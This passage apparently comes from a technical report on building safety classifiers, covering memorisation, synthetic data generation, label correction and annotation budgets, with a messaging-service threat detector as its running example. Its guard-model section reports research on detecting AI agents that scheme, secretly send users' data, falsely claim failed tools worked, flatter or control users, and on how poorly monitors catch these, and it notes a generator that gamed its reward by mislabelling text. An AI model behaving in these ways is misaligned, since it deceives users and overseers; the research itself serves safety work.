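Suppose one of the service's 10,000 training messages is a threat about a wooden overcoat. If such threats make up one message in 10,000, a service that receives a million messages a day will get about 100 of them daily, so learning from the example is worthwhile. If they make up one in ten million, the service will get one every ten days, and the example hardly matters. A single example is not enough to tell which rate is correct. A model that learns nothing from single examples will miss the useful ones, and when many kinds of input are about this rare, the losses add up.

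Feldman treats the data as a mixture of subgroups with different frequencies. He assumes that a model often cannot predict a subgroup's label until it has trained on an example from that subgroup. In that case it has to memorise the label, meaning that it gets the example right if the example is in the training set and would probably get it wrong otherwise. The central result, in its simplest form, is:

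expected error ≥ lowest possible error + *τ* × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong)

Here *τ* is the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once in *n* examples. If *α* is a subgroup's frequency, then

*τ* = E[*α*²(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[*α*(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is the average over the possible frequencies. If nearly all subgroups are either common or vanishingly rare, *τ* is tiny and single examples can be ignored. It is larger when many subgroups have frequencies near 1/*n*.

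Feldman works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subgroups, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subgroup, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. Getting them all wrong would add about 8 percentage points. With ten classes, a guess is right a tenth of the time, which reduces the increase to Feldman's figure of about 7 points. With two equally common classes, it would be about 4. The effect on a threat classifier is worse than these figures suggest, because its default guess is "harmless", so failing to learn these single examples would lower its recall on threats.

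The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a mislabelled message belongs to a large subgroup, the error is detectable from the other examples, and memorising it can do harm. But a message that is the only one of its kind has no similar examples to compare it with, so fitting its label is the best option, provided that the label is more likely to be right than wrong. This gives the service a reason to have an expert check unusual examples before anyone deletes them.

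It is less certain how much of this applies to a fine-tuned classifier. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, cautions that memorisation may hurt when the noise rate is high and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. A pre-trained language model may also have learned what "wooden overcoat" means before fine-tuning, which weakens the assumption that it cannot predict the label.

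Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on photographs. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of a dataset, and compared the models that had trained on a given example with those that had not. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, about 32% of the training examples had a substantial memorisation score, meaning that training on the example raised the chance of classifying it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the test set, for which at least one memorised training image made a significant difference, and for 1,298 of these only one did.

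The pattern also appears in text. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, fine-tuned a small language model on 6,920 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Removing the 30% that the model had memorised most lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The most memorised sentences tended to mix praise with criticism, such as a negative one that opens by describing the film's promise.

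Both experiments removed equal numbers of examples, so dataset size cannot explain the differences. The differences are under one point, but they probably understate the value of unusual examples that are correctly labelled. Feldman and Zhang found mislabelled images among those with high memorisation scores, and removing the mislabelled ones should help accuracy. The tests also measured average accuracy, in which rare kinds of input count for little. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features.

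### Holding the size of the training set fixed

Suppose the service adds 2,000 threats in slang to its training set and recall rises from 70% to 76%. The variety may have helped, or the classifier may have needed more threats of any kind. To find out, the service should train a second classifier on the original set plus 2,000 threats of the kinds already in it. Both training sets should have the same share of threats, and both classifiers should train for the same number of steps. The difference in recall between the two classifiers measures what the slang contributed.

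Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pre-trained models on different collections of photographs, then fine-tuned them to identify 182 animal species in pictures from wildlife cameras. They measured robustness as how much better each model did on pictures from new cameras than its score on familiar cameras would predict. With the total fixed at 60,000 pre-training images, using four times as many classes or four times as many images per class gave the same robustness. Reducing the number of subclasses within each class, such as breeds within "dog", by up to a factor of three also made no difference, but reducing the total number of images lowered robustness.

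This is good evidence that gains attributed to variety can come from quantity. It is weaker evidence that a threat classifier can do without variety, because the experiment varied pre-training, where a model learns general features. A narrow classifier's fine-tuning data have to show where the boundary between the classes lies, and adding more examples of the kinds already included can't make up for a missing kind of threat.

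Ablations of safety classifiers, which remove part of a system to measure its contribution, are often hard to interpret. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents guard models for AI agents, compared two sources of training data and found that combining them generalised best, though the combined set was also larger than either source alone. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a system that generates safety classifiers for fine-tuned language models. The system still performed well with up to four training domains removed, but got sharply worse when more were removed. Removing a domain makes the training set smaller as well as narrower, unless other examples replace it. A second *HyperSafe* experiment removed one category of data at a time. Removing instruction-following data let through substantially more harmful output, while removing any other category had little effect, so the number of categories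 would be a poor measure of useful diversity.

### Guard models on unfamiliar failures

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test guard models on kinds of failure missing from their training data. Commercial guard models are trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a kind of failure the data doesn't cover. The researchers therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations, chosen to exclude seven kinds of failure. They used a language model to check samples of the data for the excluded failures. It found few matches for most kinds, but marked 7.8% of the training sample as resembling the "controlling" conversations described below. The researchers attribute that figure mainly to errors by the checking model.

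Feng and colleagues set each threshold so that the guard model flagged 1% of safe conversations of a familiar kind. At that threshold, a model built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. Across the seven unfamiliar kinds, it caught an average of 31.3%. The average they report is 38.8% because it includes the familiar set.

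Results varied widely around that average. The guard model caught 82.7% of conversations in which the assistant manipulated the user into harmful actions, which resemble ordinary harmful advice, but none of those in which the assistant wrote insecure code. A larger version with 27 billion parameters did only slightly better, averaging 32.9% on the unfamiliar kinds. Adding both out-of-distribution detectors to the 9-billion-parameter version raised its average to 39.2%, but left recall below 3% on insecure code and on both kinds of deception about tools.

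### Separating variety from similarity

More varied training data might fix this. Feng and colleagues tested the idea by adding some of the unfamiliar kinds to the training set, but some kinds resemble each other, which makes the results hard to interpret. Training on one form of deception about tools raised recall on the other from 0.6% to 28.4%, which may only mean that the two test sets are similar.

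To address this, they compared two ways of using the same extra data. One example is scheming, in which the assistant's visible reasoning reveals a hidden harmful plan. For the "union" result, they trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the other six kinds, and counted a scheming conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. For the "all-but-one" result, they trained a single guard model on the original data plus all six kinds. Both results benefit if one of the added kinds resembles scheming. If the all-but-one result is clearly better than the union result, that resemblance cannot easily explain the gain, and the combination of kinds probably contributed.

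| Unfamiliar kind of failure | Original data | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use, such as secretly emailing a user's data | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
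| Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |

For this model, combining kinds helped greatly with scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference to most of the others. Feng and colleagues repeated the test with five more models, and the gain on scheming appeared in all six. The gain on hidden tool use disappeared in two, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. On controlling conversations, the single model did worse than the union every time.

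The comparison favors the union in one way and the single model in another. Each of the six models in the union is allowed to wrongly flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they may flag as many as 6%, while the single model is limited to 1%. This makes the union hard to beat and may hide some of the benefit of variety. However, the single model trains on more data. When scheming is the held-out kind, it gets 9,229 extra conversations, while each model in the union gets between 583 and 2,203. A comparison with the amount of training data held fixed would give the single model about 1,500 extra conversations, drawn evenly from the six kinds.

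The gains on tools also need to be checked against safe tool conversations, which MOOD lacks. All the added tool conversations are unsafe, so a guard model could score well by treating every tool call as suspicious. Such a model would be useless for monitoring agents that routinely use tools.

### Five hundred examples

An experiment at NVIDIA seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write out its reasoning before judging whether a prompt or response was harmful. The training examples came from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and a much larger model supplied the reasoning for them. The researchers then varied the number of training examples and measured the model's average F1 score on public benchmarks.

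| Training examples | Passes through the data | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.774 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.746 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.840 |
| Full dataset | 5 | 0.841 |

With 50 passes, 500 examples came within 3% of the full dataset. The table also lets us separate the effect of more distinct examples from the effect of longer training. Fifty passes through 500 examples and five passes through 5,000 both amount to 25,000 training examples, counting repeats, and the run with 5,000 distinct examples scored about one point higher. Going from 5 passes to 50 on the same 500 examples added about eight points, so much of the apparent benefit of more data came from longer training.

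This tests quantity more than diversity, because Sreedhar and colleagues chose the 500 examples at random from a dataset that already covered 13 categories of harm and included disguised requests. A random sample of that size has a better than 99% chance of including a kind of input that makes up 1% of the dataset, but only about a 39% chance of including one that makes up 0.1%. The sample therefore includes most of the common kinds of input but misses many of the rare ones. A test of diversity would compare this sample with 500 examples from a single category, or with 500 rewordings of the same few requests.

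The average also masks a drop in F1 on harmful responses from WildGuardMix's own test set, from 0.785 with the full dataset to 0.716 with 500 examples. On another set of responses, F1 rose slightly. The result may not apply to a classifier that outputs only a score, because each training example included about 300 words or word fragments of reasoning, which gives the model far more to learn from than a label does. The NVIDIA team trained its label-only model on the full dataset, so there is no result for 500 labels without reasoning.

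A second experiment compared WildGuardMix, which contains more role-play and other disguised requests, with the simpler Aegis 2.0. With 5,000 examples from each, and reasoning for both, the average scores were 0.842 and 0.841, so the extra disguised requests seem to have added nothing on average. But both datasets consist of chat prompts and responses, as do the benchmarks behind these averages. A service could reasonably conclude that it needs fewer examples of each familiar kind, but it would be rash to conclude that it can leave out whole kinds.

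### The same case in several formats

Pham and colleagues studied what happens when the format changes but the underlying problem stays the same. For example, a plan to leak private data can appear as a request in a chat or as one step in an agent's log. They had a language model rewrite 1,000 cases from publicly available safety datasets as longer conversations, records of a single agent, and records of several agents working together. Together with the original prompts and responses, these made 8,482 training examples. The agent records were split almost evenly between safe and unsafe, so the format alone did not indicate the label.

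Pham and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard model for chat, on these examples and tested it on three benchmarks with formats or policies that it had not trained on. The benchmarks were ATBench, which contains agent records; PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a model can tell if an agent broke a written policy; and DynaBench, which pairs each conversation with a different policy. They also added two terms to the usual loss. A contrastive term trains the model to represent versions of the same case alike and different cases differently, and a calibration term penalises misplaced confidence.

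| F1 (out of 100) | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard model | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned with the usual loss | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned with both extra terms | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The full method gained 45 points on average, about 32 of them from ordinary fine-tuning on the new data. Performance on ordinary chat prompts and responses fell by an average of only 0.35 points. The first row shows that a classifier that scores around 80 on chat can miss almost everything in an agent's log, which is a serious problem for a service that starts to monitor agents with a chat classifier.

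Pham and colleagues also removed one format at a time. Without the single-agent records, F1 fell by about 4 points on ATBench and PolicyGuardBench and by 1 on DynaBench. Removing the prompts, responses or conversations did not lower F1 by as much as 0.4 points on any benchmark. The formats' unequal sizes complicate this comparison, because single-agent records make up 47% of the examples and prompts only 12%. The original model had also learned to judge prompts and responses before this training began, so removing them affected it less.

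Adding examples with written policies from PolicyGuardBench's training data raised F1 on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but by less than half a point on the other two benchmarks. Pham and colleagues varied the format of 1,000 known cases, and they do not claim that the model will recognise new kinds of harm. A messaging service that rewrote its plain threats as group chats and voice transcripts could expect to catch more plain threats in those formats, but it would still need someone who knew slang such as "wooden overcoat", meaning a coffin, to identify coded threats.

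## Generating varied examples without spoiling the labels

Once someone has explained that "wooden overcoat" means a coffin, a language model can write hundreds of threats that use the phrase, in whatever tone or format the messaging service requests. Each threat's label records only what the service asked for, and the text is less likely to match it when the service pushes the model towards unusual wording.

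### How variety pulls text away from its label

Annotators label collected text after it is written, but generation starts with the label. The service prompts a model with a kind of text and a label, such as "a message to a former business partner" and "threat of violence", perhaps with a few examples, and the model writes text to match.

The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Because it mostly draws likely tokens, a thousand requests for a threat will produce many messages close to "I'm going to kill you". Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, measured the effects of two common controls for making the output more varied.

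One control is temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities. If a token's original probability is *pᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is:

*pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*)

Suppose the message so far is "Talk to the police and I'll", and the model gives "kill" a probability of 80%, "hurt" 15% and "understand" 5%. At a temperature of 0.3, "understand" falls to about 0.01%. At 1.3, it rises to 8.5%, while "hurt" rises to about 20%. The higher temperature produces more kinds of threat, but also more friendly messages labelled "threat". The risk recurs at every word, so longer messages have more chances to stop matching their label.

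The other control is logit suppression, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared often. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a token's probability. Chung and colleagues penalised the 100 most frequent tokens. A token that made up 1% or more of the text so far lost 7.5 from its logit, which divides its odds by about 1,800, and rarer tokens among the 100 lost proportionally less. The words that recur across examples of a class are often the ones that place them in it, so suppressing those words can change the label. In a collection of threats, "kill" might soon be nearly banned, and the model could turn to "wooden overcoat", slang for a coffin, or to "you'll regret this", which may not be a threat of violence at all.

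### What the trade cost on eight tasks

Chung and colleagues had GPT-3 write training data for eight classification tasks, such as telling clickbait from news headlines, formal sentences from informal ones, and grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3, turned logit suppression on or off, and started with or without a few real examples. They then fine-tuned BERT classifiers, usually on 5,600 generated examples each, and tested them on real data.

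For most tasks, a model trained on real data checked whether each generated text matched its label. Diversity was the average distance between the texts' BERT embeddings, and a similar distance measured how closely the generated texts resembled real data.

High temperature and logit suppression both generally made the text more varied and the labels less accurate, and logit suppression had the larger effect on both. Either control alone still produced better classifiers than generating at a temperature of 0.3 with neither, so the benefit of more variety outweighed the harm from less accurate labels. Using both controls brought almost no gain over high temperature alone.

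Cautious generation also produces label errors. In a task that involved sorting sentences from medical papers by their role, GPT-3 was asked for background sentences and wrote many that began "The purpose of this study was", which state an objective. The diversity controls sometimes raised label accuracy in that task by making GPT-3 repeat this mistake less often. This matters because a classifier learns a consistent error far more easily than a random one, as Zhu's work on rule-based labels showed.

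Chung and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to predict a classifier's accuracy from three properties of its training data. The coefficients were 0.48 for label accuracy, 0.23 for diversity and 0.20 for similarity to real data, all statistically significant. Higher values of each property were therefore associated with more accurate classifiers when the other two stayed the same, which is evidence that diversity is useful in itself.

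Label accuracy is a percentage and diversity is a distance, so their coefficients can be compared only if both are on a common scale. The coefficients therefore shouldn't be read as showing that one point of label accuracy is worth two points of diversity. Differences between tasks may also explain part of the 0.48. In the grammar task, GPT-3's labels were right only about half the time, no better than chance, and a task that is hard for GPT-3 may be hard for BERT too. A weighted sum also assumes that variety is worth the same whether the labels are right or wrong, which the team's second experiment contradicts.

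### Correcting labels and deleting text

In the second experiment, Chung and colleagues kept the generated text but corrected its labels, using the best available model for each task as a simulated annotator. Correcting every label raised classifier accuracy by 14.4 percentage points on data generated with both high temperature and logit suppression. Using both controls instead of neither raised accuracy by 17.8 points with corrected labels, compared with 9.4 points with the original labels. These figures imply that correction added only about six points on data generated with neither control, so it helped more when the text was more varied.

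This estimate is optimistic because, for most tasks, the simulated annotator was trained on thousands of real labelled examples, which a service that needs synthetic data usually lacks. Generating 5,600 short examples for a two-class task cost at most about $44 at the time, but someone would have to read every example to correct them all.

Chung and colleagues therefore tried a version that needed fewer labels from the simulated annotator. It labelled 90, 180 or 270 examples, and they trained small classifiers on these to relabel the rest, giving some weight to the label in the original prompt. With 180 labels, about 3% of the dataset, the BERT classifiers trained on the most varied data outperformed, on average, GPT-3 classifying the test items after seeing up to 18 examples. The relabelling was less effective on tasks with many classes, and it sometimes made labels worse on film reviews,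 where the generated labels were already good.

Deleting generated texts that fitted no label, such as a "film review" that consisted only of a title, did not help in the same way. One of the researchers looked for such texts in a sample of 360 from each task, and the researchers trained small classifiers on those judgements to remove similar texts from the full datasets. Label accuracy rose or stayed the same, and diversity fell or stayed the same. The effect on the final classifiers was inconsistent, even when the researchers compared datasets of equal size.

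There is good reason to expect correcting labels to work better than deleting examples. Suppose the service requests 1,000 threats and 200 drift into harmless messages. Deleting those leaves 800 correct examples, while relabelling them keeps all 1,000. The 200 relabelled messages are especially useful because they probably share much of a threat's wording. For example, "Talk to the police and I'll understand" is bad training data when labelled "threat" but becomes a good boundary case once it is relabelled "harmless". Chung and colleagues suspect that their deletions removed examples near the boundary.

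However, the correction experiment relabelled texts that had the wrong label, while the deletion experiment removed texts that had no correct label. Only four of the eight tasks had enough texts without a correct label to study, and in one of those the deletion classifier had just five examples to learn from. A fair comparison would delete the same mislabelled texts that the other experiment corrected.

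### Written rules first, variety second

GPT-3's labels in those experiments were a few words long, such as "clickbait". Developers of guard models now often start from detailed written rules, which make the label harder to misread. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment more than 300 lines long, in which every rule settles a boundary case.

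Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, used written rules to generate the training data for Anthropic's guard models against chemical weapons. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories in plain language. Purifying restricted chemicals is harmful, and explaining school chemistry is harmless.
2. A language model trained to help without refusing writes requests in each category, then harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any accidental refusals, which would otherwise enter the data as examples of the wrong thing.
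3. Automatic transformations translate and paraphrase the examples, change the surrounding instructions and add known kinds of disguise, alone or in combination.
4. The researchers add a pool of harmless requests and replies from outside contractors.

The third step adds variety after the pipeline has fixed the label. A faithful French translation of a request for restricted chemicals is still a request for restricted chemicals, whereas generating text at a high temperature can change the request. However, transformations vary only the form of a prompt, so adding a new kind of harm, or a new kind of harmless question, requires a new category in the constitution. Transformations can also fail to preserve meaning. When Sharma and colleagues built test prompts this way, they compared a model's answer to each transformed prompt with its answer to the original, and dropped the transformed prompt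 if the answers differed too much.

Larger training sets gave substantially higher recall at a fixed false positive rate. Using more kinds of transformation generally raised recall too, in a comparison that fixed the amount of data at a quarter of the full training set.

Sharma and colleagues compared training with and without synthetic harmless examples, keeping the contractors' pool in both cases, and found that including the synthetic examples improved robustness by over 40%. Harmless examples help to catch harmful requests because a classifier that gives high scores to school chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay within the limit on false alarms, and so misses more harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues also removed harmless chemistry, harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, and harmless requests unrelated to chemistry, one group at a time. Each removal reduced performance, especially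 for the classifier that checks replies.

The researchers left automated red-teaming data out of the training set for the chemical weapons classifiers. In automated red teaming, a model invents new attacks for the classifier to learn from, and adding its output to the training data had improved an earlier prototype. But preliminary tests showed that the "benign" examples in this data were so close to the harmful categories that they made the training data noisier. The researchers advise other developers to check that benign examples do not approach the boundary between harmless and harmful.

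This advice keeps labels accurate by avoiding the cases where a classifier most needs labeled examples. The finished classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited ability, because larger ones made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. A shortage of advanced but harmless chemistry in the training data could also contribute, and their experiments do not rule that out.

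Perez and Sharma (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the successor system refuses only 0.05% of production traffic. They credit changes to the classifiers, such as judging a reply together with the preceding conversation and sending only suspicious exchanges to a model that uses more compute. The improvement is therefore not evidence about how to generate training data.

### Matched pairs and balanced translations

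A pipeline can also deliberately generate examples on both sides of the boundary instead of avoiding it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents two openly available guard models from Astroware AI, extends the constitution to 2,940 narrow subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the pipeline pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that share their topic and vocabulary. For example, it might pair a request about committing arson with a question about how investigators detect accelerants. A separate category covers violent idioms such as "kill it in the market". Harmless examples close to a harmful category make up 48% of the 1.26 million records, a larger share than the harmful examples.

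Such pairs are easy to spoil, because the harmless example becomes harmful if it includes working instructions. A language model checks each record against the rules and rewrites any that break them, so that the text fits its original label. Chung and colleagues instead left the text alone and corrected the label. Both methods keep examples near the boundary between the classes that would be lost if the faulty records were deleted.

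Transformations need the same balance. An early version of the pipeline translated only the harmful examples, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. The developers now translate both members of each pair into 46 languages.

The correction only partly worked. The smaller model still flags 68.5% of safe prompts in South Asian languages such as Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to the low share of harmful examples in these languages, 28.7% and 30.1%, compared with 45.4% for English. But European languages have an even lower share, 26.7%, and the model flags only 16.2% of their safe prompts. Translation quality may be part of the problem.

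A second model checked the translations and was meant to reject any that softened a harmful request. In a trial on Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. The developers switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba because it would have removed nearly all the harmful examples in languages that already had little data. They publish no experiment that removes the pairs, the rewriting or the translations, so it is unclear which of these contributed to the models' good benchmark scores.

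### A million synthetic queries

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested how well a very small guard model could perform when trained with generated data. They trained a classifier with 300 million parameters on public safety datasets and up to a million generated queries, half of them safe. Most of the generated queries were new, and a fifth were paraphrases. The researchers treated all the generated labels as weak.

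They tested the classifier on several benchmarks, including WildGuard and ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot. They report F1 and AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank unsafe items above safe ones across all thresholds.

| Training data | ToxicChat F1 | ToxicChat AUPR | WildGuard F1 | WildGuard AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
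| Original datasets | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| With 100,000 generated queries | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| With 200,000 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| With 500,000 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| With 1,000,000 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The first 100,000 generated queries helped greatly on ToxicChat, but adding another 900,000 reversed part of the gain. On WildGuard, no amount of generated data improved the ranking.

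Selecting from the generated data worked better than adding to it. Ilin and colleagues kept only the generated examples that closely resembled at least one real example from ToxicChat's validation set. This raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.55 to 0.77 and AUPR from 0.56 to 0.79. The test favours this method because the filter chose training examples that resembled data from the same source as the test set. If the messaging service's small real sample contained no coded threats, the filter could discard the generated ones because they didn't resemble any real example.

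The team also cleaned the original datasets by removing examples on which the classifier's loss stayed high. F1 rose on all four benchmarks, including from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat and from 0.83 to 0.87 on WildGuard. AUPR fell slightly on two of them, from 0.442 to 0.434 on ToxicChat and from 0.702 to 0.694 on a set of examples from OpenAI. These drops could be due to chance, but they are consistent with a classifier that improved at its usual threshold without getting better at ranking examples. Ranking matters more for a service that sets its own threshold.

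Ilin and colleagues then tried to generate hard examples. They fine-tuned a larger model on examples that the classifier found difficult, leaving out the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors, and used it to write 10,000 more. Training on these raised AUPR on ToxicChat from 0.74 to 0.78, although F1 fell from 0.69 to 0.57. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the generator for text that gave the classifier a high loss. The generator soon began to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, and safe text when asked for unsafe text. After two rounds, AUPR had fallen to 0.69 and F1 to 0.47.

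The reward leads to that outcome because a friendly message labelled "threat" also produces a high loss and is easier to write than a real threat that is hard to classify. Rewarding difficulty is safe only if something independent of the classifier checks that the label still fits.

### Seventy-four generators and two checking models

To get varied examples, *SingGuard-NSFA* gave 74 open language models the definitions of 185 kinds of risk to AI agents. Each model wrote pairs of risky and harmless examples with similar wording. Another model then labelled every example without relying on the intended label, and the pipeline discarded any example where the two labels differed. A larger model repeated the check at the end. The pipeline removed near-duplicates only among examples with the same label, so two almost identical texts with opposite labels could both remain.

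The examples came from two rounds of generation. In the first round, the generators received only the definition of a risk. In the second, they also received a risky example from the first. The developers trained models on each round separately and on both together, then tested them on their own benchmark and on queries adapted from five public datasets.

| Training data | Number of queries | Smallest model, own benchmark | Smallest model, public sources | Largest model, own benchmark | Largest model, public sources |
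|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 484,862 | 94.55 | 87.71 | 96.70 | 90.23 |
| Definitions and an example | 451,156 | 93.20 | 87.64 | 96.58 | 91.37 |
| Both | 935,405 | 94.88 | 88.55 | 96.95 | 91.29 |

The scores are F1 out of 100. Combining the rounds nearly doubled the training data but added at most 0.84 points to the better round's score. For the largest model on public sources, the second round alone scored slightly higher than the two combined. At this scale, more data of a similar kind adds little, whether through variety or quantity. The developers did not compare using 74 generators with using one, which would have tested their main source of variety.

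High scores on their own benchmark also warrant some caution. Its labels came from a vote of seven models, two of which had also checked the training data, so the training set and the benchmark may share some errors.

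## Dividing a budget between more labels and better labels

The messaging service can spend its labelling budget on cheap labels for new messages, expert labels for new messages, or additional labels for messages it has already labelled. The best choice depends on the prices, how often annotators are wrong, and how many labels the service already has.

### A second label or a new message

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied when a second label is worth more than a new example. They wrote the cost of a training set as:

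cost = *U* × (number of examples) + *L* × (number of labels)

Here *U* is the cost of obtaining an unlabeled example, and *L* is the cost of one label. The experiments used simulated annotators who gave the right label with a fixed probability. Decision trees were trained on these labels and tested on correct ones. In one comparison, the annotators were right 60% of the time and an example cost three times as much as a label. For the same money, five labels per example beat one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other.

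When examples were free, the better use of the budget depended on how much the model could still learn from new ones. On a mushroom dataset, with 100 examples and annotators who were 60% accurate, adding labels to the same examples helped more than labeling new ones. With 50 examples and annotators who were 80% accurate, labeling new examples helped more, because even perfect labels on 50 examples would have left the model short of data.

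The earlier formula for random noise, which values an example at (1 − 2*e*)² of a correctly labelled one when the error rate is *e*, gives a rough price at which relabelling starts to pay. Dividing that worth by the cost, for one label and for a majority of three, gives these break-even points:

| Accuracy of one annotator | Worth with one label | Worth with three labels | Three labels pay if an example costs more than |
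|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.7 labels |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.7 labels |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 4.1 labels |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.97 | 9.0 labels |

The calculation assumes a model that averages out random errors perfectly. Decision trees probably don't, which would explain why relabelling sometimes gave better results even when examples were free.

Messages cost the service almost nothing, but at the rate Chen, Beland and colleagues found in their 30,000 posts, an annotator must read about 123 posts to find one threat. Finding another threat therefore costs far more than any figure in the last column, though another harmless message costs nearly nothing to find. This suggests labelling every message once and buying two more labels only for those marked "threat".

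With the 5% random noise assumed earlier, buying two more labels for each of the 1,719 posts marked "threat" would raise the labeling cost by 11%. The extra labels would cut the false threats from 1,488 to about 145, but about one real threat would be relabeled "harmless". Threats that the first annotator marked "harmless" would stay mislabeled.

Sheng and colleagues assumed that annotators are equally likely to err on every example, and they list this as a limitation. A second label is worth much less when annotators make the same mistake, as with the overcoat threat.

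### Weak labels at a tenth of the price

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the choice between cheap labels and good ones. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, on each task and used it to produce weak labels. They then trained a much larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10.

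The table shows the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three common-sense tests recast as yes-or-no questions. The purchases are calculated from the share of weak labels in the best mix, assuming the service spends the whole budget.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak share of labels | Approximate purchase | Weak share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 170 weak | 100% |
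| $65 | 70% | 100% | 650 weak | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 1,220 weak, 135 good | 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 420 weak, 980 good | 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 4,097 good | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose divide these budgets into three regimes. In the quantity-dominant regime, up to about $64, the buyer can't afford enough labels of either kind to finish training the model, so every dollar is best spent on weak ones. In the mixed regime, from about $256, the buyer can afford enough weak labels to get most of their benefit. Another dollar of weak labels improves the model less than a dollar of good ones would, so the best plan buys both. In the quality-dominant regime, from about $1,024, good labels alone are enough.

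In the table, 30% of the labels bought for $1,025 are weak, which seems to conflict with the last boundary. But those labels cost only 4% of the budget, so a plan without them would be nearly the same. Accuracies varied by one to three points between repeated runs, so the exact shares matter less than the direction of the trend.

The price of $0.10 excludes the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model on each task, nearly twice as many as the largest budget in the table could buy. A service without those labels would need another source of weak labels, such as crowdworkers or a language model that can follow written rules without further training.

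To apply the results, suppose that an expert's label costs the messaging service $2 and a weak label $0.20. The ratio is the same as in the experiment, so the service can read its budget in units of one expert label:

- With $500, or 250 units, it would buy about 1,180 weak labels and 130 expert ones.
- With $2,000, or 1,000 units, it would buy about 960 expert labels and 410 weak ones.
- With $8,000, or 4,000 units, it would buy only expert labels.

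This plan fails if the service picks its messages at random. About eight of 960 random messages would be threats, whereas Mallen and Belrose drew from pools with equal numbers of each class. The service could first use weak labels to search its traffic, then send the experts a more even mixture. That mixture would still contain too few of the threats that the weak labeller misses.

Another limit is that the extra examples in the experiment came from the same datasets as the first ones. The results show the value of 1,000 more messages of familiar kinds, but the service can't use them to decide how much to set aside for voice transcripts, coded threats or a new language. Mallen and Belrose also note that their benchmarks were not reliable enough to study classifiers that are more than 99% accurate, for which good labels might be more or less important.

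### Paying for a larger model instead

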